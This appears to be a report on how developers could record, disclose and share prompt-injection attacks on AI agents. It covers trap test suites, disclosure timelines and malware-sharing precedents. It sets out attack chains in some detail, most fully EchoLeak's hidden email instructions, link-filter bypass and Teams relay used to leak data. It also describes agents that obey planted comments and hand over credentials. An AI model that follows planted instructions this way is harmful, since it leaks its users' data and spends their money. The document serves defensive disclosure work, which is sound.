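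Signed feeds, such as prompt-shield's prompt-shield-signatures, are a simpler way to distribute rules. In the design Munirathinam describes, a single publisher signs each release with a private key kept offline, and every copy of the detector checks the signature with a matching public key that it ships with. An attacker who broke into the download server could then block the feed but couldn't make the detectors accept a false rule.

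Munirathinam knew of no other signed feed for language-model security, but Raucle's *Sigstore for AI Threats* (2026) describes one from another open-source project. Raucle signs each rule separately as well as the whole feed, so users can still verify a partial copy. Users choose which publishers to trust, and a publisher can withdraw only its own rules. The feed began with twelve rules: eight text patterns, two fixed strings and two checks for suspicious invisible or direction-changing characters.

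A valid signature proves who published a rule and that nobody has altered it since, but the rule may still be wrong. Raucle's records contain a pattern, a severity, categories and the publisher's identity, with optional fields for expiry and withdrawal. They have no field for the agent that was attacked or how often the attack worked. A developer can use a feed of these records to block known text, but not to find out whether its own agent was at risk.

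### Why the payload is not enough

A record of an attack needs to include the exact model version, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and whatever was in memory at the start, because all of these can affect whether the payload works. For example, a system prompt that tells the agent to buy nothing beyond the user's list may prevent the attack, and a note left in memory from an earlier visit may help it succeed. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version, because a developer can update the model without notice and keep the same name.

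Attack payloads are of little use on their own, even in large collections. Krawczyk and colleagues report that HiddenLayer reviewed public prompt-injection datasets. HackAPrompt, one of the largest with 602,000 samples, was among those HiddenLayer did not recommend, because it had no labels and covered a narrow range of attacks.

The record also needs the number of trials and the number of successes, because a developer can't tell from the success rate alone how precise it is. An attack that worked in 3 of 5 runs and one that worked in 60 of 100 both have a success rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 88 per cent for the first and from about 50 to 69 per cent for the second.

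In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, an AI insurance company, call for a common way to describe what an agent was doing, which safeguards failed and what the consequences were. They say this would let others test their own agents for the same weakness. Testing from a written account is hard because the second developer has to rebuild the attack and may get an important detail wrong.

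### Traps as runnable tests

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) show what a reusable test could look like. They built practice websites with deliberate security flaws and asked agents to exploit each flaw to find a secret string (the flag). They then added traps to the same sites without changing the flaws or their solutions. Some traps contain instructions, and others contain false evidence, such as a message that makes a fake flag look correct.

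Each trap starts as a template in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read. The template has an identifier, a short description and fields for the mistake the trap should cause, the channel through which an agent will see it, what it points to, its wording and its place on the page. Parts of the wording are left blank. For example, one template is a note that directs the agent to a fake administration page, with blanks for the phrasing and the address.

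A program fills in the blanks and saves the result as a second file. It picks the values using a seed, a number that makes its random choices repeatable, so another developer can recreate the same trap or change the seed to generate variants. It also checks that no fake address clashes with a real one needed for the solution. A third kind of file lists all the traps and their labels.

When an agent requests a page, the software inserts the trap into the site's normal response. A separate check opens the page in a browser and confirms that the trap appears in the HTML, the visible text or the version meant for screen readers. Without that check, a developer might conclude that its agent had resisted a trap that never reached the page.

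Golinelli and colleagues ran each model five times on each combination of site and trap, and five times on each site without a trap. The runs without traps are essential for judging the traps' effect. DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved one challenge in all five runs without a trap but in only two of five with certain traps, which suggests that those traps did harm. Gemma-4 31B solved the same challenge in two of five runs without a trap and three of five with one of the traps. This isn't good evidence that the trap helped, because the model was unreliable even without it. Results varied between runs even though the researchers had set the models' temperature to zero, which is meant to reduce randomness.

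The tests also recorded effort, which a field for success or failure would miss. One false error page added 39 steps to a task that Gemma normally finished in about 10, although Gemma still found the flag every time. The two most harmful families of trap cut GPT-OSS 120B's successes by roughly half to two-thirds.

Golinelli and colleagues ran each combination only five times and did no significance tests. They also didn't check whether adding harmless text would have slowed the agents down. Their traps appear only in web pages and don't adapt to what the agent does. To work as an exchange format, the YAML files would need extra fields for who found a trap, where it appeared and who may see it. A developer who wanted to test the kettle trap would also have to build a practice shop, but could then rerun the test after every model update, which a written report doesn't allow.

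### A worked record

The record below describes the kettle trap. All the details and numbers are invented. "Members" means that only developers in the exchange should see the entry.

| Field | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | Record 0147, version 2; found 3 September 2026 | Public |
| Source | Found in a deployed agent's logs; one page, no known victims | Public |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001; the page presents a paid extra as a checkout rule | Public |
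| Location | Product description, in text that styling hides from people | Public |
| Payload, in neutral words | About 40 words of English, addressed to automated buyers, asking them to add a warranty | Public |
| Exact payload and saved page | Stored separately | Members |
| Page address | Stored separately | Members, until the shop has had time to respond |
| User's task | Buy the cheapest kettle with good reviews | Public |
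| Product, model version and system prompt | Full details | Members, until the developer has a fix |
| Tools and permissions | Reads pages, edits the basket, pays up to £60 without asking | Public |
| Memory | Empty at the start of each run | Public |
| Result with the trap | Added the warranty in 14 of 40 runs; paid for it in 9 | Public, without the product's name |
| Result without the trap | Added the warranty in 0 of 40 runs | Public, without the product's name |
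| What stopped it | The spending limit blocked payment in the other 5 runs | Public |
| Detection rule | A NOVA rule, with examples it should and should not flag | Members |
| Runnable test | A practice shop and a trap template | Members |

The 40 runs without the trap show that the agent doesn't normally buy warranties. The runs with the trap have separate counts for the model's mistakes and the financial losses, because a spending limit can prevent the loss even when the model makes the mistake. A developer whose agent has no spending limit should expect 14 losses in 40 runs rather than 9.

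The neutral description also protects any agent that reads the public report. Unit 42's post warns agents not to extract text from its images or follow the links in its list of indicators, but leaving the payload out is safer than relying on agents to obey a warning.

Other developers can learn what to test for from the public entries, but the restricted ones would save an attacker work. Publishing the detection rule, for instance, would show attackers which wording to avoid. The runnable test contains a working attack, so it needs the same protection as the payload. A public version of the test could ask the agent to add free gift wrapping instead of a warranty, but agents may agree to a harmless extra more readily, so its success rate wouldn't show how often the real attack succeeds.

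Sixteen fields may also be too many for a busy security team. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only the core fields, without the optional classifications. An exchange could require only the technique, the agent's permissions and the trial counts in a first report, and ask for the rest once another member confirms that its own agent is vulnerable.

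## Telling the affected developers before the public

The developer of the agent in the kettle example needs time to fix its product before anyone publishes the full record. Software companies and researchers handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. This works best when one developer can fix one product, but a trap may work on several developers' agents, and those developers might all lack a complete fix.

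### From private report to publication

The finder first sends the developer's security team enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The team acknowledges the report, repeats the attack, rates its severity and writes a fix. It usually also reserves a number in CVE, the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities, so that people who later discuss the flaw know they mean the same one. Many large developers are CVE Numbering Authorities, which means they number the flaws in their own products. Once the fix is out, the developer publishes an advisory and the finder usually publishes a technical account.

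People who find a flaw often give the developer a deadline to fix it before they publish, commonly 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make that figure standard. If the developer produces a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. For flaws that attackers are already using, the team allows only seven days.

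The main argument for a deadline is that without one, a developer can postpone the repair indefinitely while its users remain exposed and unaware. Keeping quiet doesn't stop a criminal from finding the same flaw. A fixed date also helps a developer's security staff get engineers' time.

Some repairs take longer than 90 days, and publishing an attack before the repair is ready gives attackers instructions. A developer rushing to meet a date may also release a fix that covers only the exact attack in the report. Users of ordinary software also need time to install updates, but this matters less for an agent that runs on the developer's servers, because one change there protects every user. A reasonable compromise is a default of 90 days, with an extension for a developer that can show progress.

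### EchoLeak from report to publication

EchoLeak is a flaw that let one crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found it after spending about three months working out how Copilot operates, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's account of the attack, describes a chain of weaknesses. The email's instructions were written as if for its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. The researchers repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics, which made Copilot likely to retrieve the email whatever the user asked about. Copilot then followed the instructions and put the most sensitive data it could find into a web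 address.

Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The researchers used an image instead of a link so that the browser would request the address without a click. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address passed to it and so relayed the data to the attacker's server.

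Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to the public CVE record reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft tried a fix that month, but in May it found further problems around the flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Microsoft and Aim both published on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the CVE record lists no known exploitation.

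Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side". He partly blamed the novelty of the flaw, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, before Microsoft had dealt with the problems it found in May. Waiting was probably right here, because Microsoft was working on a fix and nobody seems to have been exploiting the flaw.

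Other cases don't settle how long a reasonable wait is. An earlier Copilot injection flaw, which required the user to click a link, was discovered in February 2024 and fixed in July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a user's inbox, was fixed faster. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August.

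EchoLeak might not have received a CVE number a few years earlier. In *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), Microsoft explained that it numbered flaws in its cloud services when customers or others in the industry had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), it promised to number critical cloud flaws even if customers had nothing to do, citing new CVE rules. Under those rules, a numbering authority should assign a number if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if other parties need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so the flaw qualified only because of the harm it could cause.

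The resulting record is of little use to another developer. It describes the attack in one sentence, classes it as an injection and has a dash where the affected version should be. It also contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ partly because Microsoft counted the flaw as letting an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component, and the database did not. A developer that wanted to test its own assistant would need Ravia's account.

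Microsoft could fix EchoLeak because much of the attack chain consisted of ordinary web flaws. Engineers can correct a link filter or stop a Teams service from relaying requests even if the model can still be fooled. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping outside content of embedded images and the kind of link the filter had missed.

### Three bounties and no CVE number

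In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he had found with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the GitHub Copilot Agent. All three can run inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a software project. An attacker could plant instructions in text the agents read there, such as a comment, and steal the keys and access tokens available to the job.

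All three companies paid Guan's team a bounty, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, as Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Anthropic paid $100, raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its documentation, according to ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws*. The same article criticizes vendors' tendency to describe flaws in AI itself as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk".

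The companies have a partial defence, because if the underlying weakness is that a model can treat data as instructions, a CVE record would have no repaired version to recommend. Giving a CVE number to every successful injection would also fill the database with rewordings of the same attack. Documentation may be a better place to warn users about a lasting danger.

However, the case for a CVE number seems stronger here than for EchoLeak. Project owners decide which agents to run in GitHub Actions and which keys to give them, so they had a risk to assess and perhaps settings to change. The CVE rules list that as a reason to assign a number. An owner who had already installed one of these agents would probably not reread its documentation, but many security teams automatically check for new CVE records.

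Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number but not this attack on GitHub Copilot, so company culture can't fully explain the difference. AI companies' other products do sometimes get numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions three CVEs in Anthropic's Git MCP server, a connector that lets agents work with code repositories. In each case, the company that made the product strongly influences whether its flaw gets a number. Someone who finds a flaw and disagrees with the company's decision can appeal to the body above that company in the CVE system, which for Microsoft is MITRE.

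### Why a fix may not last

Microsoft's fix blocked one attack route through Copilot but did not remove the weakness that Aim had exploited. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) described another injection flaw in the same product. The security company Varonis had found that a crafted web address could make Copilot expose emails and authentication codes. Microsoft also patched this flaw, CVE-2026-42824.

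A CVE number therefore suits a particular route through a particular product, such as the Teams relay, better than a model's general tendency to obey planted text. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects more broadly in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He was talking about agents that overstep by themselves. EchoLeak shows that his objection doesn't hold for every injection, but it does apply when only the model's judgement is left to repair.

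The variation between runs also makes it hard for developers to show that such a repair has worked. Suppose the kettle agent's developer retrains its model and then sees no purchases of the warranty in 20 runs. The true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a large number of runs without a success, a rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs:

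3 ÷ 300 = 0.01

The developer would need about 300 consecutive runs in which the attack fails to be reasonably sure that it now works less than 1 per cent of the time. The finder and the developer should agree on the number of runs before the retest, or they may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. The developer should also repeat the test after each model update, since an update can bring the flaw back.

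The third difficulty is that competing products can share a weakness. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied traps that contain false data instead of instructions. For example, an email can include text laid out like a second email from a colleague, and the agent may treat that text as a real message from them. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With data in JSON, a common format for tool outputs, the attack succeeded in 31 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With simplified web pages, it succeeded in 33 to 100 per cent.

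The same study shows that a general repair can make an agent much less useful or leave it open to many attacks. Without added defences, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 86.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks, and 49.1 per cent of the false-data attacks on it succeeded. A strict version of CaMeL, the design that tracks where data came from, stopped every attack but cut the completion rate to 36.5 per cent. Adding unpredictable labels to the data kept completion at 83.3 per cent, but 28.7 per cent of attacks still worked.

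Choi and colleagues also found that a less strict version of CaMeL lost track of where some data came from. They judged this to be a programming error and reported it to CaMeL's developers, who could fix it like any other bug. Someone who finds an attack can often separate it in this way into bugs that developers can fix and a weakness that they can only reduce.

### Telling many developers at once

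Spectre and Meltdown are the best-known precedent for a flaw shared by competitors. They arose from how processors guess what work to do next, and they could let one program read another's secrets. Project Zero reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies brought in operating system makers and large cloud providers, and the group planned to publish together on 9 January 2018.

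The processor flaws became public six days earlier than planned, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, and began to work out the reason. Some smaller operating-system projects and cloud companies had received little or no warning. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. It first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed this to installing updates. Those who knew about the flaws had kept them secret for seven months, partly by not telling organisations that would have to respond.

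Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, an invented figure, the chance that at least one of n recipients leaks is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That gives about 10 per cent for 5 recipients, 33 per cent for 20 and 64 per cent for 50. Real recipients differ much more than this. A developer that fixes an agent on its own servers leaves few public traces, but an open-source project may reveal the attack through the code that fixes it. A longer wait also gives everyone more time to make a mistake.

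These risks justify telling developers in stages. The finder could start with the developers whose fixes would protect the most users and any whose product the attack depends on, such as the Teams relay in EchoLeak. The finder can tell open-source projects shortly before publication, but early enough for them to prepare a fix privately. Telling the largest companies first leaves customers of small ones exposed for longer, so the stages should be days or weeks apart, not months.

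The finder can also warn other developers about the general pattern of an attack while withholding the details. The pattern behind EchoLeak is that an assistant is at risk if it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and has some way to send data out. This was already known by the time Aim published, and Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen it in "a dozen different products". Warning other developers about it in January would have helped attackers very little. The details worth withholding were the overlooked link format and the Teams relay.

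Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw. Gruss told Goldman that he hoped other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up", and Aim offered temporary protections to clients whose other agents might be affected. Neither Ravia nor Goldman mentions a private warning to other developers. Aim sells protection for AI products, so its clients had an advantage over other companies. Security companies may normally earn their living this way, but being a client is a poor basis for deciding who gets a warning.

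Choi and colleagues reported their attacks directly to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the developers of Nanobrowser, an open-source web agent, before submitting their paper. The three large companies acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper. Acknowledging a report doesn't commit a company to fixing the problem, and a research team has little power to make four organisations keep to one timetable.

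A neutral coordinator can take over that work. It finds the right contacts, passes on questions, sets a common date and decides how to handle a developer that doesn't answer. CERT/CC and CISA do this for ordinary software. For AI systems, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) directs people to submit non-public demonstrations through CISA's vulnerability-reporting form. Its checklist covers the model's version, any agent platforms in use, and the hostile prompt with the model's response. It leaves out how many runs succeeded, so a finder should add that.

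### Bounties and protection for researchers

In the GitHub case, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid for reports of injection against agents. OpenAI acknowledged the attacks that Choi and colleagues reported, which isn't the same as paying for the report. A bounty programme gives a finder a contact and some assurance that the company wants the report. But Anthropic's $100 is a small reward for a flaw the company rated critical, and it won't attract many people who could spend months on a product, as Aim's researchers did.

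Some bounty programmes also require the finder to keep a report confidential until the company agrees to publication. A finder who accepts such terms from one developer may be unable to warn its competitors about a weakness they share. Bounty programmes for agents should therefore let finders describe the technique to other affected developers, even if the details of the company's own product stay private.

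Researchers who test a live agent also take legal risks. They may breach the company's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or accuse them of breaking a computer-misuse law. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that the arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those for software. They propose a standard form for flaw reports and rules for responsible testing, to help companies reproduce flaws and decide how urgent they are. They want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

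That last proposal addresses the largest gap in the EchoLeak and GitHub cases. It is probably also the hardest of the three to carry out, because somebody has to pay for the infrastructure and competitors have to trust whoever runs it. A safe harbour is easier to introduce because a company can offer one alone, but it covers only that company's products. A researcher who wants to test a trap on six developers' agents needs permission from all six, and few will ask when one refusal could stop the study.

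The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some protection to people who share what they find. According to CISA's fact sheet, it exempts qualifying reports from public-records requests, bars regulators from using them in enforcement, and limits liability for information shared through the official process. These protections cover the sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures, but not the testing that came before it. Congress originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on it should check whether it is still in force.

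### What a finder should do

A finder should first find out whether anyone is already using the attack, because that determines how much time there is. A live page with a harmful trap counts as use, even if there are no known victims, but a researcher's demonstration doesn't. The finder should then check whether the attack works on more than one product, either by testing other agents within their rules or by asking their developers to run the test.

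Finally, the finder should list each step the attack needs and ask whether a developer could definitely block any of them. If so, the attack is fixable in practice, even if the model remains easy to fool. The table suggests what to do in each case. The time limits come from software practice, and nobody has shown that they are the best for agents.

| Situation | Nobody is known to be using it | Attackers are already using it |
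|---|---|---|
| One product, fixable | Report it privately, request a CVE number and allow 90 days. Publish after the fix. | Report it the same day and allow about seven days. Then publish a warning and any steps users can take. |
| One product, no complete fix | Ask the developer to reduce the agent's permissions or block the ways data can leave. After 90 days, publish the technique and the remaining risk. | Ask the developer to switch off the affected feature. Warn deployers within days. |
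| Many products, fixable | Bring in a coordinator. Tell developers in closely spaced stages and set one publication date. | Tell every affected developer and a coordinator at once. Publish within about seven days, even if some fixes are late. |
| Many products, no complete fix | Send the technique to all affected developers, and the payload only to those that will test it. Publish the technique on an agreed date. | Send the technique and indicators to all affected developers at once. Publish a warning for deployers without the payload. |

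If a developer doesn't reply, as happened with Nanobrowser, the finder should try a coordinator and still publish on the agreed date. If a developer calls the behaviour expected, the finder can ask it to say so in a public advisory. A developer that is making real progress deserves more time, as Microsoft did over EchoLeak, unless attackers start using the flaw.

The kettle trap belongs in the bottom right-hand cell if other developers' agents also buy the warranty. The page is live, and no developer can guarantee that its model will never treat a false checkout rule as real. Each developer can still require the user's approval for any item the user didn't ask for, which would prevent most of the losses. Somebody also has to get the page taken down. The shop may have planted the trap itself, so the finder may do better to contact the company that hosts the shop's website.

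## How malware and threat data are shared in conventional cybersecurity

Someone who finds a trap that fools many agents has to contact each developer separately, then repeat the process for the next trap. Conventional cybersecurity has permanent channels for sharing threat reports. Four kinds are widely used, and they differ in who pays, who may join, what members have to contribute and how quickly a report reaches members.

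### VirusTotal's pool of samples

VirusTotal, a service launched in 2004 and now owned by Google, collects suspicious files. Anyone can upload a file or submit a web address for free, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists check it, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. The uploader sees which scanners flagged the file and what each one called it. The companies behind the scanners also see the results, so a company whose scanner missed a file that 40 others caught knows its scanner needs fixing. Paying customers can also search the collection and download the files.

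VirusTotal returns results as soon as the scanners finish. For some web addresses, it queries the blocklist's owner directly, so a newly blocked address shows up immediately.

VirusTotal is free for individual researchers and costs small teams at least $5,000 a year, under prices announced in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). Large organisations pay according to their size and how much they contribute. Companies that supply a scanner can get a free feed of "blindspots", presumably files that their own scanner missed. Security vendors that contribute no detections don't qualify for any of these plans.

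That exclusion goes back to a dispute in 2016. Until then, a security company could automatically collect other companies' verdicts without offering its own scanner. An executive at the antivirus company Trend Micro claimed that some smaller firms used this data instead of maintaining their own detection signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that any scanning company wanting other companies' results would have to add its own scanner to the public site, and that new scanners would need a certificate or independent reviews. VirusTotal also told vendors not to copy each other's signatures without checking them, and not to use the results to compare antivirus products.

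SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry* reported that the change worsened relations between traditional antivirus companies and their newer "next-generation" rivals. VirusTotal has nonetheless kept the rule for a decade.

### Industry bodies and linked servers

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership organization that shares security warnings within one industry. The best-known is FS-ISAC, which banks and other financial firms set up in 1999 and fund through dues based on firm size. A member that sees an attack can report it to the center, which can warn other members without naming the victim. Sharing is largely voluntary, so how quickly a warning spreads depends on when the victim decides to report the attack. The UK government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide*, which gives FS-ISAC as an example, describes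 a trade-off between reporting early, when the information may be wrong, and reporting late, when it may no longer be useful.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 14 security professionals, nine of whom used information from sharing communities. One, at an oil and gas company, often learned from other companies in the sector about threats before paid providers reported them. But bank analysts said that contacts at other banks were often too busy to send more than a few indicators or a short note, and that one community sent so many emails that an analyst's team tended to ignore them.

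MISP is free, open-source software for exchanging threat data. Each organisation runs its own server and links it to others. The ECB's *CIISI-EU community rulebook* describes one such network for European financial infrastructure, in which every member's server connects to a central one in Luxembourg. Members keep their records on their own machines and choose which ones to send. A setting on each record limits who can receive it, for example only one community or also the communities connected to it.

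MISP itself doesn't require anyone to contribute. Each community decides who may join and what members must contribute, and members pay for their own servers and staff. Linked servers can pass on a record within minutes, but only after an analyst decides to publish it.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's quota

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) is a non-profit group of security companies, many of which compete. It began in 2014 with a handshake between two chief executives, according to Palo Alto Networks' post *We Can’t Do It Alone*. Its author, who was joining the alliance's board, writes that the alliance allows no "free riders or pay-to-play". Every member has to connect to the alliance's platform and share a minimum amount of threat data, according to the ISAO Standards Organization. Members also pay fees. The alliance promises a board seat to charter members, who commit the most money and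 staff, according to its membership page, as quoted in the forum thread *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*.

The alliance's head, Michael Daniel, explained an early version of the quota to Computerworld. Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A new observable, such as a web address or a malware file, earned 5 points. Each piece of context, such as the group behind the attack or the industry it targeted, earned another 10. A member could therefore meet the quota with 2,000 bare observables, or with about 286 that each came with three pieces of context:

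10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000

10,000 ÷ (5 + 3 × 10) ≈ 286

The alliance may have changed these numbers since, but the principle is good because it rewards members for explaining what they send. However, the score doesn't depend on whether anyone else finds a submission useful.

In an opinion piece praising the Cyber Threat Alliance, Neil Jenkins writes that its members share more than 3.5 million indicators a month and use them to protect customers within minutes. Members also generally share research with each other 24 to 72 hours before publishing it, according to the Dark Reading announcement *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies*. Both accounts are favourable to the alliance, and neither includes the number of attacks that members stopped as a result.

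| Model | Who pays | Who may join | What they must contribute | How fast a report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Google and paying customers | Anyone may upload; security vendors face conditions | Security vendors must supply a scanner | When the scan finishes |
| FS-ISAC | Members, through dues | Financial firms | Sharing is largely voluntary | After a member decides to report |
| MISP | Each organisation, for its own server | Each community decides | Each community decides | Within minutes of publication, if servers synchronise automatically |
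| CTA | Members, through fees | Mainly security companies | A minimum amount of threat data | Near real time for indicators; 24 to 72 hours before publication for research |

### How good the shared data is

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malware hashes. The feeds came from public lists, paid services and ThreatExchange, a sharing platform run by Facebook. The researchers collected data every hour from December 2017 to July 2018 and compared address feeds described as covering the same kind of threat.

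Most addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 73 per cent for scanners (machines that probe others for weaknesses), 88 per cent for machines that guess passwords, and more than 97 per cent for the other four kinds of threat. The hash feeds overlapped even less. In six of the eight, more than 95 per cent of the hashes appeared in no other feed. The address feeds had shown much the same pattern in 2016.

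Li and colleagues also estimated how many scanners the feeds missed. They monitored a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where a machine that contacts many addresses in quick succession is probably scanning. In three months they saw 20.7 million scanners. Together, the scanner feeds listed less than 2 per cent of these, and about 10 per cent of those that had probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day. Most of the feeds also listed scanners late, typically by one to three days.

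Some entries were wrong or unusable. The researchers found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, in 21 of the 47 address feeds. A company that automatically blocked every address in those feeds would have cut its staff off from ordinary services.

Li and colleagues couldn't get the most expensive feeds, but Bouwman and colleagues obtained data from two leading vendors because one of the researchers was an intern at a customer. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Bouwman and colleagues compared the two vendors' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track between 2013 and 2018. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21 per cent, for its internet addresses.

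When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first, on average. This average is weak evidence because it rests on 16 cases in which one vendor was first and 28 in which the other was. It also leaves out the great majority of indicators, which the second vendor never listed, so it understates the delay.

The 14 customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed worried surprisingly little about missed threats. They mainly wanted sources that saved their analysts time, and all of them valued context that helped them understand an alert. One said that a paid source had "negative value" because its alarms were mostly false. Developers with small security teams will probably want the same things from an exchange for agents, so clear explanations of a few traps may help them more than thousands of unexplained page addresses.

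### What low overlap can and cannot show

Low overlap might seem to prove that each feed misses nearly everything, but it can have another cause. Suppose two developers each find 1,000 traps and 30 of these are the same. If each had sampled at random from one large set of traps, the standard estimate of the set's size would be:

1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,300

Each developer would then have found only 3 per cent of the traps. But if one developer's agents mostly read email and the other's mostly shop, they may be searching almost separate places. The total could then be as low as 1,970, the number of different traps they found between them, in which case each would have found about half.

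Li and colleagues think both explanations apply to the feeds. There are many threats, different collection methods find different ones, and attackers don't target everyone equally. For example, about half the files in a sample from Facebook's large malware feed were on VirusTotal, but none of its scanners flagged them. The researchers suggest that these files may have come from attacks aimed specifically at Facebook and its users.

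Low overlap shows that a member can learn of many indicators from others that it would not have found alone, but those indicators may be incorrect or irrelevant. For example, a list of email traps is of little use to a developer whose agent never reads email.

Overlap also depends on what counts as a match. Both studies compared exact addresses and hashes, so two feeds could cover the same campaign and share no entries. This problem is likely to be worse for traps because attackers can easily reword them. Two developers with no identical payloads could still have encountered the same few techniques, and they would discover this only by comparing descriptions of the techniques.

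### How traps differ from malware

A malware file is fairly stable. Its hash identifies every exact copy, and another company can run the file next month and usually see the same behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that hash feeds only grow, because a malicious file doesn't become harmless. But internet addresses change hands, so the researchers treated an address as out of date after 30 days if its feed gave no expiry date.

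A verdict on a trap can become outdated, much like a verdict on an address, because both the page and the agent's model can change. A shared verdict therefore needs a date. Traps differ from malware only in degree here, since some malware also stays inactive when it detects an analyst's machine.

ClawHub, the marketplace for agent skills, already screens them with a conventional malware database. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub hashes each skill and looks for a match in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, VirusTotal's Code Insight tool analyses the skill. ClawHub approves skills judged "benign", adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day.

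The hash lookup is probably the least useful part, because a skill is easy to alter. The Decoder also reported that the compromised skills often contained no malicious code and instead told the agent to download and run it. A scanner has to interpret such instructions to catch them. VirusTotal's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026) reports that VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 skills by February 2026. ClawHub's checks still missed some malicious skills.

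Hashes work better for AI models that contain malware. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of several malicious model files from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A developer can check a download against that list as it would check any other program.

A service like VirusTotal for traps would have to run each submission repeatedly on many agents. With 20 agents and 40 runs on each, one trap would need 800 runs, and a thousand submissions a day would need 800,000 runs a day. The service would have to group similar traps and test one from each group. Developers would probably also want VirusTotal's rule against comparing products, even though customers would have good reason to want the comparison.

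#### Competition

Antivirus companies compete on detection, yet they can share malware samples because a sample reveals little about the product of the company that found it. An agent developer, however, reveals a weakness in its own product if it reports that the kettle trap fooled its agent in 14 of 40 runs. It can avoid this by sharing only the page and the technique, but then other developers don't get the evidence that the attack works. A better compromise is to share the result without the product's name, as in the kettle record.

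Companies that sell protection for agents are much more like antivirus companies. They profit from knowing about traps, and finding one in the wild doesn't embarrass them. They may be the easiest members to recruit first, although they can't see everything in a developer's logs.

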